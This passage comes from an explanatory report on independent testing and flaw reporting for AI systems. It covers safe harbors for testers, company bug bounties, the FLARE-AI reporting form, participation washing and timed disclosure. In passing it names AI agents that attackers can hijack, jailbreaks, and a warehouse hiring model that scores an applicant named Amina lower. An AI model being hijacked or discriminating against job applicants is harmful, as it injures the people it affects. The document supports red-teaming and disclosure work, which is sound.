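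In some places it is illegal to possess sexual images of children, real or AI-generated, for any reason, even as evidence for a report. Longpre and colleagues found that few of the 12 reporting systems gave guidance on this.

### What outside testers may do now

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* asked developers to make two voluntary promises. The first, a legal safe harbor, was not to sue people who tested in good faith and followed established rules for disclosing flaws. The second, a technical safe harbor, was not to close those people's accounts. The paper also proposed that a company should not be the only judge of good faith. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support in March 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. A year later, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025)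 summarised a paper by 34 authors that called for researcher protections and a shared system for reporting flaws.

Testers now have some of this protection. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research. But Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research.

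HackerOne launched its own safe harbor for AI research in January 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorised research, and to support researchers if someone else does. The scheme is voluntary, so testers still have to check whether a company has adopted it and what research it has authorised.

The main developers reward outsiders mostly for faults that resemble security holes. OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems in March 2026. It covers AI agents that an attacker can hijack, leaks of the company's confidential information and ways around account restrictions. It excludes replies that break content rules without demonstrable harm. OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a clear remedy. A biased hiring decision would probably have to qualify under this provision.

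OpenAI requires a hijacked agent's behaviour to be reproducible at least half the time. It does not set this standard for bias. The standard would work badly there because the ten-point bias against Amina appears in only 30% of single pairs.

Google's AI bounty also excludes jailbreaks and alignment issues, although SecurityWeek says the company encourages people to report them. Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop describes it, allows testers to do only the minimum needed to prove that a vulnerability exists. This suits security holes, which one demonstration may prove, but proving a bias can take hundreds of requests. Anthropic says it supports testers' right to publish what they find and asks only to coordinate the timing.

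Longpre and colleagues have built an open-source form, also called FLARE-AI, to make reporting easier. It has six required fields and up to 30 in all, while the forms they compared had between 7 and 53. Early on, the tester states whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and the answers determine which other questions appear. The tester can download the finished report or send it to several developers, security agencies and public databases at once.

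The form also accepts anonymous reports, which only three of the 12 existing systems do. Anonymity could matter to people who depend on a platform, especially after Uber re-identified the volunteers in the fare study. Security researchers tried early versions of FLARE-AI using flaws they had already found, but nobody has measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. Someone reporting a probe should include both versions of the input and every answer, even if the form doesn't require them.

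### Credit without power

A company can gain credit for inviting the public to test its system and then ignore what people find. Ojewale and colleagues call exploitative or token involvement "participation washing". Auditors they interviewed wanted fair pay for testers and wanted affected people to help develop systems as well as audit them. A practitioner in Deng and colleagues' study warned that a company that collects reports from marginalised users without fixing anything risks engaging in "an ethics-washing activity".

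The way a company frames a test can also exclude the most serious objection. Another practitioner in that study asked, "what if users believe this AI product shouldn't even exist?" In a contest to find biased replies from the warehouse model, an applicant who thinks no model should reject people for jobs would have little chance to say so.

Defenders of public testing can point out that, under public pressure, Twitter dropped its automatic crop and Instacart ended its price tests. In both cases, outsiders chose the question and published the results without an invitation, so the cases support independent testing more than company-run events. The invited testers at DEF CON in 2024 got a smaller change, a warning added to a model's documentation.

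The successes at Twitter and Instacart don't show how often pressure works. Both companies could switch off the feature that people objected to, which is easier than repairing a biased model, and campaigns that fail, like that of the Yelp business owners, are easier to forget.

Deng and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from security research, in which whoever finds a flaw gives the company a fixed period to repair it before publishing. This could reduce companies' fear of sudden bad publicity while leaving testers some leverage. For the warehouse model, both sides would have to agree beforehand on what counts as a repair. If the company could decide this alone, it might remove the names from CVs and declare the problem solved. A stricter agreement would require someone outside the company to repeat the full test on the live system, changing other clues to an applicant's background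 as well as the name.
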